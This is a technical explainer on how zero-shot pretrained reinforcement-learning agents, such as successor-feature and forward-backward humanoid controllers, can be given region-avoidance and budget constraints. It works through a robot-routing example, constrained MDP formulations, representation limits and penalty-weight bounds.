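# Adding avoidance and budget constraints to zero-shot pretrained agents

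## What a zero-shot agent is and what a constraint asks of it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. A standard agent learns from a single reward, so it learns only one task. A zero-shot agent first gathers experience of its environment without any task reward. It receives a task only when somebody wants to use it, as a goal to reach or a reward function to maximise, and must then act well without further training.

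In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier already gave "fetch this object while avoiding that area" as the sort of command such an agent should follow at once. Fetching the object is a goal, which is easier to handle than the constraint of avoiding the area. The constraint is harder because these agents typically have one input, which the task already occupies, and because "avoiding" can mean at least four different things.

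### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward r assigns a number to each state or step. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

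Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after t steps shrinks by the factor γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

The related quantity Q^π(s,a) is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Q is more useful for control because an agent that has Q for every action can do at least as well as π by taking the action with the highest Q.

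A robot has to cross a room that contains a forbidden area X. It gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Route A goes straight across in 4 steps and enters X at step 2. Route B goes around in 8 steps but runs along the edge of X, and at step 4 the robot slips in with probability 0.1. Slipping in doesn't delay it. The discounted reward is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for route A, 0.9⁸ = 0.430 for route B, and 0 for standing still.

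We can also assign a cost of 1 to each step spent in X, with the same discount. Route A then has a cost of 0.9² = 0.81 every time, route B has an average cost of 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066, and standing still has a cost of 0. A user who cares only about arrival should get route A. For a user who also cares about time spent in X, the right choice depends on the exact constraint they have in mind.

### Three kinds of pretrained agent

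To count as zero-shot, an agent may do only limited work after it receives the task. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out fine-tuning, explicit planning and "substantial computation", but concede that the last of these has no agreed bound. Their strictest standard, which they call instant extraction, requires that the work of producing a policy not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. Several ways of adding a constraint go beyond this standard into what they call a fuzzy region, because they query the agent repeatedly or search among its policies.

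The simplest kind of pretrained agent is the goal-conditioned policy, which takes a target state as an extra input and tries to reach it. Its training needs no external reward, since any state in the data can serve as a goal and the data records whether the agent reached it. At test time, a user can specify only a target state. Touati and colleagues note that a goal-oriented agent cannot take a dense reward, one that assigns different values across the state space. A user therefore has no way to tell it which states to avoid.

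Successor features loosen this. The idea comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Choose d numerical features φ of a step, and for a policy π learn how much of each feature it will accumulate, on average and with discounting:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

No reward appears in this definition. Suppose a user later supplies a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w. The weights are constants, so they come out of the average, and

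Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w.

ψ contains everything about the environment, and w contains everything about the task. Two features are enough for the robot, one that equals 1 on arrival and one that equals 1 in X. Route A has successor features (0.656, 0.81), and route B has (0.430, 0.066). The weights (1, 0) give a route's value, and the weights (0, 1) give its expected cost. Arithmetically, a cost is another reward, so an agent that can evaluate any reward can in principle evaluate any cost for a policy it has already stored.

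Evaluating policies is only half of the job, and Barreto and colleagues supplied a way of choosing among them. Under generalised policy improvement the agent holds several known policies π₁, …, πₙ, computes the Q-value of each for the new reward, and in every state takes the action

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q^{πᵢ}(s,a).

At each step, it follows whichever known policy has the highest expected return from the current state, so it can switch between policies along the way. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does at least as well as the best of them from every state. If the Q-values have errors of up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ). At a discount of 0.9, that is twenty times the error, so an error of 0.01 could lower the guaranteed return by 0.2, which is most of the gap between routes A and B. The guarantee also applies only to the reward used to calculate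 the Q-values. If the agent is rewarded only for arriving, the combined policy may spend more time in X than any of the policies it combines.

A library of separate policies does not scale well. Universal successor features, a later refinement, replace the library with one network that takes a task vector z, made up of reward weights, and produces both ψ(s,a,z) and the policy that maximises ψ(s,a,z)·z. At test time the agent fits the new reward to the features by linear regression and uses the fitted weights as z. With exact training, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Barreto and colleagues point out that this condition does not restrict the reward in principle, since the reward itself can always be made a feature, but this does not help with a constraint that nobody had thought of when the features were chosen.

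The third kind of agent learns its features and its predictions together. It starts from the successor measure, the expected discounted time that a policy will spend in a set of states:

M^π(s,a,X) = the sum over t of γᵗ · Pr(sₜ is in X | s, a, π).

When X is the forbidden area, this is exactly the expected cost from the robot example: 0.81 for route A, 0.066 for route B. A table of M for all pairs of states would be enormous, and there would have to be one for every policy. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replaced it with a product of two learned functions, each with d outputs:

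M = FᵀB, or in full, M^{π_z}(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′),

where ρ is the distribution of states in the training data. They describe F as a representation of the future of a state and B as a representation of the ways to reach one, hence the name forward-backward, or FB, representation. Each task vector z has its own policy:

π_z(s) = argmax over a of F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

When a reward function R arrives, the agent computes

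z = E[R(s)B(s)],

an average over states from the training data, and runs π_z. For a single target state g, z is simply B(g), up to a scale that does not matter.

The Q-value of any policy is its successor measure M multiplied by the reward and summed over states. With M factored, the Q-value of π_z for R is therefore F(s,a,z)ᵀE[R(s)B(s)]. Setting z = E[R(s)B(s)] turns this into F(s,a,z)ᵀz, which π_z maximises by definition. So π_z already takes the best action according to its own Q-function, and no improvement step can change it. This makes π_z optimal for R, even though training did not require R.

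The argument assumes an exact factorisation. Touati and Ollivier show that one exists in a finite environment once d exceeds the number of state-action pairs, but no practical system uses a d close to that size. They also prove that if an approximate factorisation is off by ε on average, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1−γ) times the largest reward, which is 30ε times the largest reward when the discount γ is 0.9. Compressing to d numbers also limits which regions and costs the agent can represent.

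The same algebra can be used to estimate cost. For a new cost function c, let z_c = E[c(s)B(s)]. Then F(s,a,z)ᵀz_c estimates the cost that the policy π_z will incur, without running the policy. But this estimate combines the policy for one vector, z, with a different vector, z_c, and pretraining does not always make such combinations accurate. Touati and colleagues found that their successor-feature agents did better when the loss fitted only the product ψ(s,a,z)·z, which is used to choose actions, rather than all of ψ. An agent trained that way can reach goals well and still give meaningless estimates of time spent in X. Their FB agents keep the full loss, which is needed to train F and B jointly, and add a term that focuses on F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

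Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten versions of successor features on 13 ordinary simulated control tasks. FB did best, reaching 85% of the score of a conventional agent trained on the same data with the rewards included. The performance of successor features varied considerably with the choice of features. Di Ventura and colleagues later computed every error term in a grid world of 104 states and found that the methods made comparable total errors but differed mainly in where the errors came from.

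### Humanoid robots as the test case

Most of the visible progress since then has been on humanoid robots. *Physical AI*, a survey from 2026, uses the term "behaviour foundation model" for *Physical AI* (2026)'s

 class of humanoid controllers that learn a broad repertoire from large-scale motion data and then carry out whatever behaviour a user specifies. All three kinds of agent are in use. The survey describes ScaleBFM, which its developers pretrained by goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, with a mask that marks which targets the user has actually set. On the FB side, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built a simulated humanoid that accepts motions to track, poses to reach or rewards to maximise.

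*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) then applied the FB approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 actuated joints. With one frozen network, the robot can track dances, move between poses and follow rewards for walking speed, wrist height or pelvis height. Rewards can also be added together, for example to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. After a hard shove, the robot runs a few steps, slows down and returns to the pose it was holding.

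A constraint would have to be specified through the reward input, where the agent is weakest. Li and colleagues found that the deployable agent was about 2.5% worse at tracking motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at reward tasks than an idealised agent with full information about the simulated robot. Part of the problem may be that the agent computes z by averaging over a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can yield a different vector, and a different policy, each time. For one of the two rewards whose scores Li and colleagues plotted, a few of these repetitions did very badly.

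Li and colleagues express the robot's state relative to its own position and facing direction, so the task vector cannot specify a particular patch of floor. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a goal-conditioned agent, built on successor features, that controls posture, world position and heading together. On a standard collection of human motions, and with an extra step that refines actions online, its error in global body position was 61.7% lower than that of BFM-Zero retrained with world position as an input. A physical G1 robot running the agent stepped back to its mark on the floor after a kick. The user still supplies only a goal, however, and the agent has no input for an area of floor to avoid.

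### A reward and a limit

The usual formal home for such a demand is the constrained MDP, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Alongside the reward there is a non-negative cost c and a limit b, and the problem is to

maximise V_r^π subject to V_c^π ≤ b,

where V_r^π is the expected discounted reward of the policy and V_c^π its expected discounted cost. No amount of reward buys permission to exceed the limit. With b = 0.1, route A is out despite its higher value, and route B is the better of the two options that remain. Much of the literature solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a price on cost that rises while the policy exceeds the limit.

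Nearly all the methods in that literature train a policy against a constraint known from the start. Wachi and colleagues sort the algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after convergence. A zero-shot agent fits neither category, because its training ends before anyone specifies the constraint.

The contrast is clearest when the robots are similar. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint into every policy update. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves the task, while meeting a condition that keeps the constraint satisfied. The paper uses this method to train whole-body skills for a G1 and collision-free flight between waypoints for a small drone. BFM-Zero also has built-in safety terms. During pretraining, a separate critic learns penalties that keep the robot within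 its physical limits, and these penalties shape the policy for every z. This is sensible for joints, since the designers know in advance that no user will want the robot to damage them, but it can't cover hazards the designers can't predict, such as where a floor will be wet on a given day.

With the weights frozen, only the agent's input and its proposed actions can be adjusted, and the input may change from step to step. The agent can respond to X only with behaviour it learned before X had any meaning.

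### Four readings of "stay out of X"

| | Route A | Route B | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Expected discounted cost | 0.81 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Probability of entering X | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Discounted cost of the worst run | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 |

The CMDP itself expresses the constraint as a limit on expected cost. This form suits pretrained agents best because successor features and FB representations store expected discounted sums. It is also the most permissive of the four forms in one important respect, since single runs may exceed the limit by any amount as long as the average stays within it. For example, Route B meets a limit of 0.1, but one run in ten has a cost of 0.656.

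*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a small example that shows how widely damage can vary between episodes under a limit on expected damage. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to c, the paper gives the optimal policy as going left with probability c/(1+c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, which implies that a third of all episodes do more than five units of damage. A policy under a hard limit of five goes left exactly five times, then right, and earns the same reward on average.

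Discounting adds another distortion. A route that is certain to enter X, but only at step 26, has an expected discounted cost of 0.065, slightly less than route B. That is appropriate for an expense that matters less the later it is due, but absurd for a stairwell that the agent must avoid at every step.

A user with a stairwell in mind may prefer to limit the probability of entry:

Pr(the robot is in X at some step) ≤ δ.

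Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of entering X, but the two are not equivalent. With both limits set at 0.07, Route B meets the limit on expected discounted cost but exceeds the limit on probability, since it enters X one time in ten. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects the two. The probability of entering X at all is at most the expected undiscounted number of steps spent there. Limiting expected steps therefore limits the probability too, though it is sometimes much stricter than necessary. A robot that enters X one time in a hundred and then stays for fifty steps has an expected count of 0.5, which is fifty times its probability of entering.

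Pretrained agents store the discounted count, which can be much smaller than the plain count. Dividing the discounted count by γᴴ gives an upper bound on the probability of entry over a run of H steps. For route B, which takes eight steps, the discounted count is 0.066 and the bound is 0.15, while the true probability is 0.1. Over fifty steps, the same division gives a bound above 12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

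Budgets usually call for a limit on every run:

Pr(total cost of the run ≤ b) = 1.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. This limit must hold on every trip, not just on average. A milder version allows the total to exceed the budget with some small stated probability. Energy use is not discounted over time, so the natural cost here is a plain sum, which can reverse the ranking of the routes. If each move drains one unit and the battery holds six, route A stays within the budget and route B exceeds it every time. A limit of at most one step in X on any run allows both routes, and A is then preferred because it has the higher value. How strict a per-run limit is depends on what the budget counts and how large it is.

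The last reading takes the constraint literally and requires the probability of being in X to be zero at every step. Of the three options, only standing still complies, and it gives up the whole task. Wachi and colleagues observe more generally that stricter guarantees usually come with lower reward. A robot already moving too fast to avoid X may have no compliant option at all.

With a limit of zero on expected cost, the four readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of exactly zero means that entry has probability zero, on every run and at every step. But a pretrained agent estimates the cost of a route from approximate features and a finite sample of states, so an estimate of 0.00 is compatible with a small chance of entry. An error of 0.01 leaves route B well within a limit of 0.1, but is enough to make it unclear whether a route meets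 a limit of zero.

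## Whether the agent can represent the region or the cost

To specify a cost or a region to avoid, the user of a pretrained agent has to convert it into a task vector of d numbers, where d might be 50 or 100. Two different costs can produce the same vector, and the agent then behaves identically for both. Every method that works through the task vector depends on this conversion, which isn't possible with an agent that accepts only a goal.

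### Features that cannot separate X from its surroundings

Successor features give a policy's cost only if some weight vector w satisfies c = φ·w in every state. The robot example met this condition because one of its two features equalled 1 in X, but a designer who did not know about X would have had no reason to include that feature.

Suppose the designer describes the floor in coarse zones instead. One feature equals 1 on the ten tiles in the middle of the room, and the other equals 1 everywhere else. Route A crosses X and two other middle tiles. Route B crosses the remaining seven and occasionally slips into X at step 4. The user fits the cost to the features by linear regression. If the training data cover the ten tiles evenly, the fitted weight is 0.1 for the middle zone, which is the average cost there, and 0 for the rest of the floor, so the agent assigns a cost of 0.1 to every middle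 tile.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| True expected discounted cost | 0.81 | 0.066 |
| Discounted time in the middle zone | 2.44 | 4.70 |
| Estimated cost | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The estimates rank the routes in the wrong order. With a limit of 0.3, the agent would accept the route that always enters X and reject the one that rarely does. More data or different weights would not help, because any w assigns the same cost to all ten tiles and route B spends longer among them.

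Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss from this kind of error. Even if the agent has learned its successor features perfectly, its policy can fall short of the optimum by up to 2/(1−γ) times the largest misfit between the true and fitted rewards in any state. The same bound applies to a cost treated as a reward. In the example, the misfit at X is 0.9, so the bound is 18. It guarantees nothing here, because a robot that sat in X forever would incur a cost of only 10.

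The regression adds to the problem because it minimises the average squared error over the data, while the bound depends on the error at the worst state. If X accounts for one stored state in a thousand, a fit that ignores X has a mean squared error of only 0.001. A low average error is therefore no evidence that the vector encodes X.

More features would solve the problem in principle. In their grid world of 104 states, Di Ventura and colleagues used zone features much like the ones above. As they raised d, the zones shrank until the features could express every reward exactly. But for universal successor features, the error in the learned predictions also grew with d, so estimates of how long a policy would spend in each zone became less reliable.

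### Blurring in forward-backward representations

An FB agent still faces a linear condition, although it learns its own features and the formula z_C = E[C(s)B(s)] accepts any cost function. Touati and colleagues caution that, with a finite d, FB policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are linear combinations of the outputs of B, which is again a d-dimensional family. Any part of the cost that is uncorrelated with B averages out to zero in the formula, so the agent ignores it.

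Touati and Ollivier showed that an exact representation exists once d reaches the number of state-action pairs. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that d cannot be smaller, because B must have a rank equal to that number. The small grid world has four actions in each of 104 states, so an exact representation needs 416 dimensions. In a continuous space, no finite d is enough.

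Reaching goals requires a much smaller d. Touati and Ollivier describe an agent on a ring of tiles that can step either way or stay put. With d = 2, B can place each tile at its own angle on a circle, and π_z then takes the shorter way around to whichever tile lies in the direction of z.

However, it cannot reliably avoid one on the way. For example, suppose there are twelve tiles numbered 0 to 11, with the goal at 0, X at 2 and the robot at 3. A reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in X gives a z proportional to B(0) − B(2), which points at tile 10. The robot steps into X, walks past the goal and stops at tile 10. A penalty larger than 2 sends it the other way round, but then it stops at tile 8 or 9. The robot should take the long way to tile 0, but no two-dimensional z produces this behaviour.

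It is possible to work out what such an agent takes X to be. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows that if a designer has no reason to expect some rewards more than others, the best policy for a given z is the optimal one for the projection of the reward onto the features. For FB the projected cost is

ĉ(s) = z_Cᵀ (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ B(s).

On the ring, ĉ is 0.167 in X, 0.144 on the tiles either side of it and −0.167 at tile 8, directly opposite. The cost in X is a sixth of what it should be, the neighbouring tiles are penalised almost as much, and tile 8 is rewarded. A user can calculate ĉ over a real agent's stored states in the same way and compare it with the intended region. FB policies come from F and not directly from this projection, so, as Ollivier notes, they match it exactly only if F is perfectly trained.

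A larger d narrows the bump. In a four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and its value map was visibly more blurred than with d = 75. They attribute this to the low-rank approximation, which favours slow, long-range patterns of movement. The approximation preserves smooth rewards but loses local detail. A one-tile error is more serious when avoiding a region than when reaching a goal, because a robot that skirts X with that error enters X.

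Sharp edges also limit what the theory guarantees. The 3ε/(1−γ) bound from the previous section assumes that F and B approximate the density of the successor measure to within ε on average, which generally fails in continuous spaces. Touati and Ollivier therefore use a weaker measure of error there, and their explicit bound then covers only Lipschitz rewards, which change by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of X is not Lipschitz, so the bound does not cover it.

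A user could replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at, say, half a metre outside X to 1 at the edge. The ramp is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the ramp cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. However, the ramp also adds a cost to the floor just outside X. If two forbidden regions are less than a metre apart, every path through the gap between them has some cost.

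Designers can also choose what the d dimensions describe. If future rewards will depend on only part of the state, B can take just that part as input, and Touati and Ollivier prove that the optimality result still holds. For the video game Ms. Pacman, they gave B only the character's position on the screen, and about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation. If the state description lacks the relevant part, as BFM-Zero's lacks the robot's position in the room, no value of d will help.

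Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, attack the linearity itself. Plain FB compares every reward with the same d features. Their version computes the task vector in blocks, and the features for each block depend on the blocks before it:

z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s,z₁)], and so on.

If z₁ indicates that the reward lies in the top-left corner, B₂ can supply features with fine detail there. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks are enough, in principle, to represent any encoding of rewards, but they use four or eight in practice.

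The gains were moderate. Performance improved by a relative 15% on reaching goals with a simulated Jaco robot arm, a task that needs spatial precision. Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity was not a key limiting factor in the environments they tested. This may not hold for constraints, because slight imprecision in representing a target usually loses the agent a little reward, but the same imprecision in representing X can put it over a limit.

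### Energy and other costs of actions

A region is a set of states, but energy use also depends on the agent's actions. The original FB theory allows for such a cost because Touati and Ollivier define B on state-action pairs, so that z_C = E[C(s,a)B(s,a)]. Common later implementations drop the action. Touati and colleagues did so for simplicity and noted that this was not essential. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on FB, also defines the reward and B on states alone.

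With such an agent, a user can still compute E[C(s,a)B(s)] from the stored steps. The resulting vector looks normal but encodes the wrong cost, because averaging over the stored actions replaces C(s,a) with the average energy that the data-collecting agent used in state s. Suppose that in every state, half of the stored steps are slow and use 1 unit of energy, and half are fast and use 5. Every state then has a cost of 3. Ignoring discounting, a policy that walks slowly for 8 steps uses 8 units, and one that runs for 4 steps uses 20. The averaged cost gives estimates of 24 and 12, so the agent will run when a user asks it to save energy.

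The proper fix has to be made before pretraining. B can take the action as well as the state as input, but the same d dimensions must then cover a larger space. It can also take a summary of each step, such as the robot's position and the energy it used, which Touati and Ollivier's theorem permits. With successor features, the designer can add energy per step as a feature, because Di Ventura and colleagues define features on the whole step, including the action. The designer can also include the last action in the state, which makes the energy just used a function of the next state.

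There is a partial fix for an agent that is already frozen with a state-only B. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that a state-only model is enough to sample the state-action pairs a policy will visit, because one can sample a state from the model and then draw an action from the policy. The same idea works with F and B. Before averaging, the user replaces C(s,a) with C(s,π_z(s)), the energy the policy would use in s. The resulting vector gives the energy use of π_z, apart from the first action, which the user can account for directly. But the vector is valid only for π_z, so it cannot serve as a task vector for finding a policy that uses less energy.

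### Reading off the cost of a policy

Suppose that the encoding is good enough, and that the agent is going to pursue a reward R with the task vector z_R. By the formula from the previous section, the expected discounted cost of its policy is

F(s,a,z_R)ᵀz_C,

where a is the first action. Here z_R determines which policy the estimate is about, and z_C determines what to measure.

F(s,a,z_C)ᵀz_C gives the Q-value of a policy that maximizes the cost as if it were a reward. It is easy to write this by mistake because it is the standard formula for the optimal Q-value with C in place of R. Touati and Ollivier prove that, for an exact representation, it equals the maximum of F(s,a,z)ᵀz_C over all z, which is the highest cost any policy could incur.

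In the robot example, a policy that maximizes the cost walks into X in two steps and stays there, for a total cost of 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. This total is the same whichever plan the robot follows, even though route B has a cost of 0.066 and standing still has a cost of 0. A user who compared this total with a limit of 0.1 would reject every plan unless the robot was at least 44 steps from X.

The mix-up occurs in practice. The blog post *Can Zero-shot RL enable test time safety?* (Min, 2025) proposes FB-safe, which runs the ordinary policy for R while the optimal Q-value for C is below the limit, and switches to a policy that also penalises cost when it is above. The switch therefore depends on the highest expected cost the robot could incur, rather than the expected cost of its current policy. This is a reasonable, cautious warning that the robot is near danger, but it does not test the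 constraint on expected cost that Min sets out to satisfy. FB-safe incurred clearly lower costs than plain FB on simulated safety tasks, but this doesn't show that the switching rule works, since the penalty alone might have had the same effect.

FB implementations often rescale z_R to a fixed length, which is harmless because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy. Rescaling z_C, however, changes the estimated cost by the same factor, so the estimate can no longer be compared with a limit. With the auto-regressive features of Cetin and colleagues, B also depends on the policy, so the user has to compute z_C as E[C(s)B(s,z_R)], with the same z_R that goes into F. The vector that encodes C as its own task is computed from different features, so its product with F is meaningless.

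If the factorisation for z_R is off by ε on average over the data, the estimated cost is off by at most ε times the largest cost of a single step. This bound is much tighter than the one on the policy's performance, which has an extra factor of 3/(1−γ). But the costs that interest a user tend to be small. At a discount of 0.9, the successor measure adds up to 10 over all states, so an error of 0.05 is half a percent of the total but three quarters of the cost of route B. Touati and Ollivier note that the loss is not observable in this kind of training, so the user will not know ε. Since training often concentrates on products that use the same z twice, the irrelevant F(s,a,z_C)ᵀz_C may well be the more accurate of the two numbers.

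### How well the estimates rank policies

Bagatella and colleagues measured how well estimates of this kind work for choosing between policies. In their very simple test environment, the agent picks a point in a plane and stays there. The constrained task is to spend as much time as possible near a goal, but less than 90% of the total time. They estimated the scores of many policies without running them, then ran them to get the true scores. A rank correlation of 1 between the estimated and true scores would mean that the estimates put all the policies in the right order.

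| Source of the estimate | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| F and B | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Separate generative model | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The estimates in the first row come from stored states, which Bagatella and colleagues weighted by F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s). For the second row they trained an additional network, during pretraining and on the same data, to generate the states that π_z will visit. Soft FB is their variant of FB, whose policies are more random. (The paper calls the coefficients Spearman correlations in one place and Pearson correlations in another, but a footnote confirms that they are based on ranks.)

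A correlation of 0.13 is close to useless, but plain FB ranks policies well on other tasks in the same environment, reaching 0.98 with an ordinary reward and 0.90 on reaching a goal. Time spent in X is also an ordinary discounted sum, so by itself it should give correlations closer to these. The limit is more likely to be the source of the trouble. If every estimate is 20% too low, policies stay in the right order of reward, but some that spend 95% of their time at the goal appear to respect the limit. A constraint therefore requires estimates of the right size as well as in the right order. Within each column the policies come from the same kind of agent, so the large improvement from the first row to the second reflects better estimates, not better behaviour.

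It is uncertain how far this extends to robots. The task involves a single decision, and its constraint limits time at the goal rather than forbidding a region elsewhere. Bagatella and colleagues found that the generative model made no significant difference to Soft FB in most tasks on simulated walking robots and a maze.

A generative model also lets the user measure cost without encoding X. The user generates states for π_{z_R}, checks each one against the exact outline of X, and divides the fraction inside by 1−γ. For energy, the user also draws an action in each state and averages the energy used. The network may still blur the states it generates, and small costs take many samples to measure. Route B spends 0.66% of its discounted time in X, so 1,024 samples, the number Bagatella and colleagues used here, would contain about seven from X. With sampling error alone, the estimated cost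 would be 0.066 ± 0.025.

Samples can show that π_{z_R} enters X too often, but the user needs a different z to get a policy that enters it less. The direct way to compute one is to include the cost in the reward and encode both with B.

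## Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The simplest way to make a frozen agent pursue R and avoid X is to give it the single reward R − λC. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. The agent needs no training for this, because the encoding is linear:

z = E[(R(s) − λC(s))B(s)] = z_R − λz_C.

The user encodes the reward and the cost once each. Trying a different λ then takes one subtraction, and the agent runs π_z as it would for any other task. With successor features, the user combines the fitted weights similarly, as w_R − λw_C.

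Only the encoding is linear, though. The optimal Q-function for R − λC is not a weighted sum of the optimal Q-functions for R and C, because each assumes a different policy. An FB agent avoids this problem by passing the combined z to F, which then predicts the future under a new policy. Those predictions have to be accurate at z_R − λz_C. Touati and Ollivier train F on random vectors pointing in all directions, so training gives this combination some coverage but doesn't focus on it.

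### The range of weights that works

With a penalty, the robot compares its options by V_r − λV_c:

| λ | Route A | Route B | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.424 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.154 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 10 | −7.444 | −0.226 | 0 |

At 0.1 the robot walks straight through X, at 1 it goes around, and at 10 it doesn't move. Routes A and B score the same when the reward lost by the detour equals λ times the cost it saves:

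λ = (0.6561 − 0.4305)/(0.81 − 0.0656) = 0.303.

Route B scores the same as standing still when its whole reward equals λ times its remaining cost:

λ = 0.4305/0.0656 = 6.56.

Any weight between 0.303 and 6.56 gives route B, which meets a limit of 0.1 on expected cost. (Some limits fall between the costs of the available policies, and no λ meets those exactly; a later section deals with them.)

Both ends of the range depend on facts the user may not have, even though the upper end is more than twenty times the lower. If the robot slips into X with probability p, the upper end is 0.656/p. On a wet floor with p = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.47 and 1.31, and a weight of 5, which was fine on a dry floor, stops the robot. The range also depends on the length of the detour. If route B took 12 steps instead of 8, with the same risk of slipping, the range would be 0.50 to 4.30. A user who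 can draw X on a floor plan therefore still can't work out λ without knowing how the robot moves.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward. The robot in the example gets its reward once, on arrival. If the reward function instead equals 1 at the goal, the robot receives that reward at every step it stays there, which at a discount of 0.9 makes each route worth ten times as much. The thresholds rise to 3.03 and 65.6, so with a weight of 1 the robot now goes through X.

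These thresholds also assume an agent that represents X perfectly. If the encoding keeps only a sixth of the cost in X, as on the ring of tiles, a weight of 1 has roughly the effect of a weight of 0.17, and the robot crosses. The user can't assume that such errors will stay small. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that whenever d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, there are rewards for which the agent's error in the optimal Q-value is arbitrarily large, and R − λC could be one of these rewards.

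### Choosing a weight that is always large enough

A cautious user might look for a λ that guarantees a low cost whatever the details. Suppose π maximises V_r − λV_c, and compare it with any other policy π₀. Since π scores at least as well,

V_c^π ≤ V_c^{π₀} + (V_r^max − V_r^{π₀})/λ,

where V_r^max is the highest value any policy can reach. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, derive bounds of this shape for runs that exceed a budget: the required λ is the reward that a strictly compliant policy gives up, divided by the amount of violation the user will accept.

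If π₀ is the policy of standing still, the robot's expected cost is at most 0.656/λ. Guaranteeing an expected cost of at most 0.1 therefore requires a weight of λ = 6.56, which is also the weight at which the robot stops moving. The bound is correct, but it does not account for route B. A weight of 1 would have given the same protection and kept most of the reward.

Approximation puts a floor under the guarantee. The earlier bound lets an FB policy fall short of the optimum by 3ε/(1−γ) times the largest reward, and for R − λC with λ above 1, the largest reward in absolute terms is λ itself. Adding this shortfall to the bound and dividing by λ gives

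V_c^π ≤ V_c^{π₀} + (V_r^max − V_r^{π₀})/λ + 3ε/(1−γ).

The last term does not shrink as λ grows. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is 30ε, so an error of ε = 0.01 allows an expected cost of 0.3 however large λ is.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for something slightly different: the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy avoid X as well as possible, for all task rewards within a given range. This suits a zero-shot agent, whose user might want one penalty for every task. Their setting differs from the robot's in three ways. Rewards are undiscounted, entering X ends the run, and a policy has to finish eventually, which rules out standing still. A policy counts as safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in X. The penalty they arrive at is

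P = (r_max − r_min) × D/K.

D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and policies. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

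The proof compares an unsafe policy with a safe one. Switching to the safe policy gives up at most r_max − r_min per step for D steps, and lowers the probability of incurring the penalty by at least K from some state. If the penalty times K exceeds the most reward the switch could give up, the unsafe policy can't have been optimal. Where actions have little effect, K is small and the penalty must be large, because even a good choice only slightly lowers the chance of incurring it.

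Suppose X ends the run in the robot example, and A and B are the only routes. Route A always ends in X after 2 steps. Route B ends in X one time in ten and lasts 7.6 steps on average. Then D = 7.6 and K = 0.9, so P = 8.4. But this task needs no penalty, because route A never reaches the goal and route B already earns more. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state a converse to their theorem, that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe for every reward. This example contradicts that converse. The penalty is better understood as sufficient for the worst reward in the range, and it can be far too large for a particular reward.

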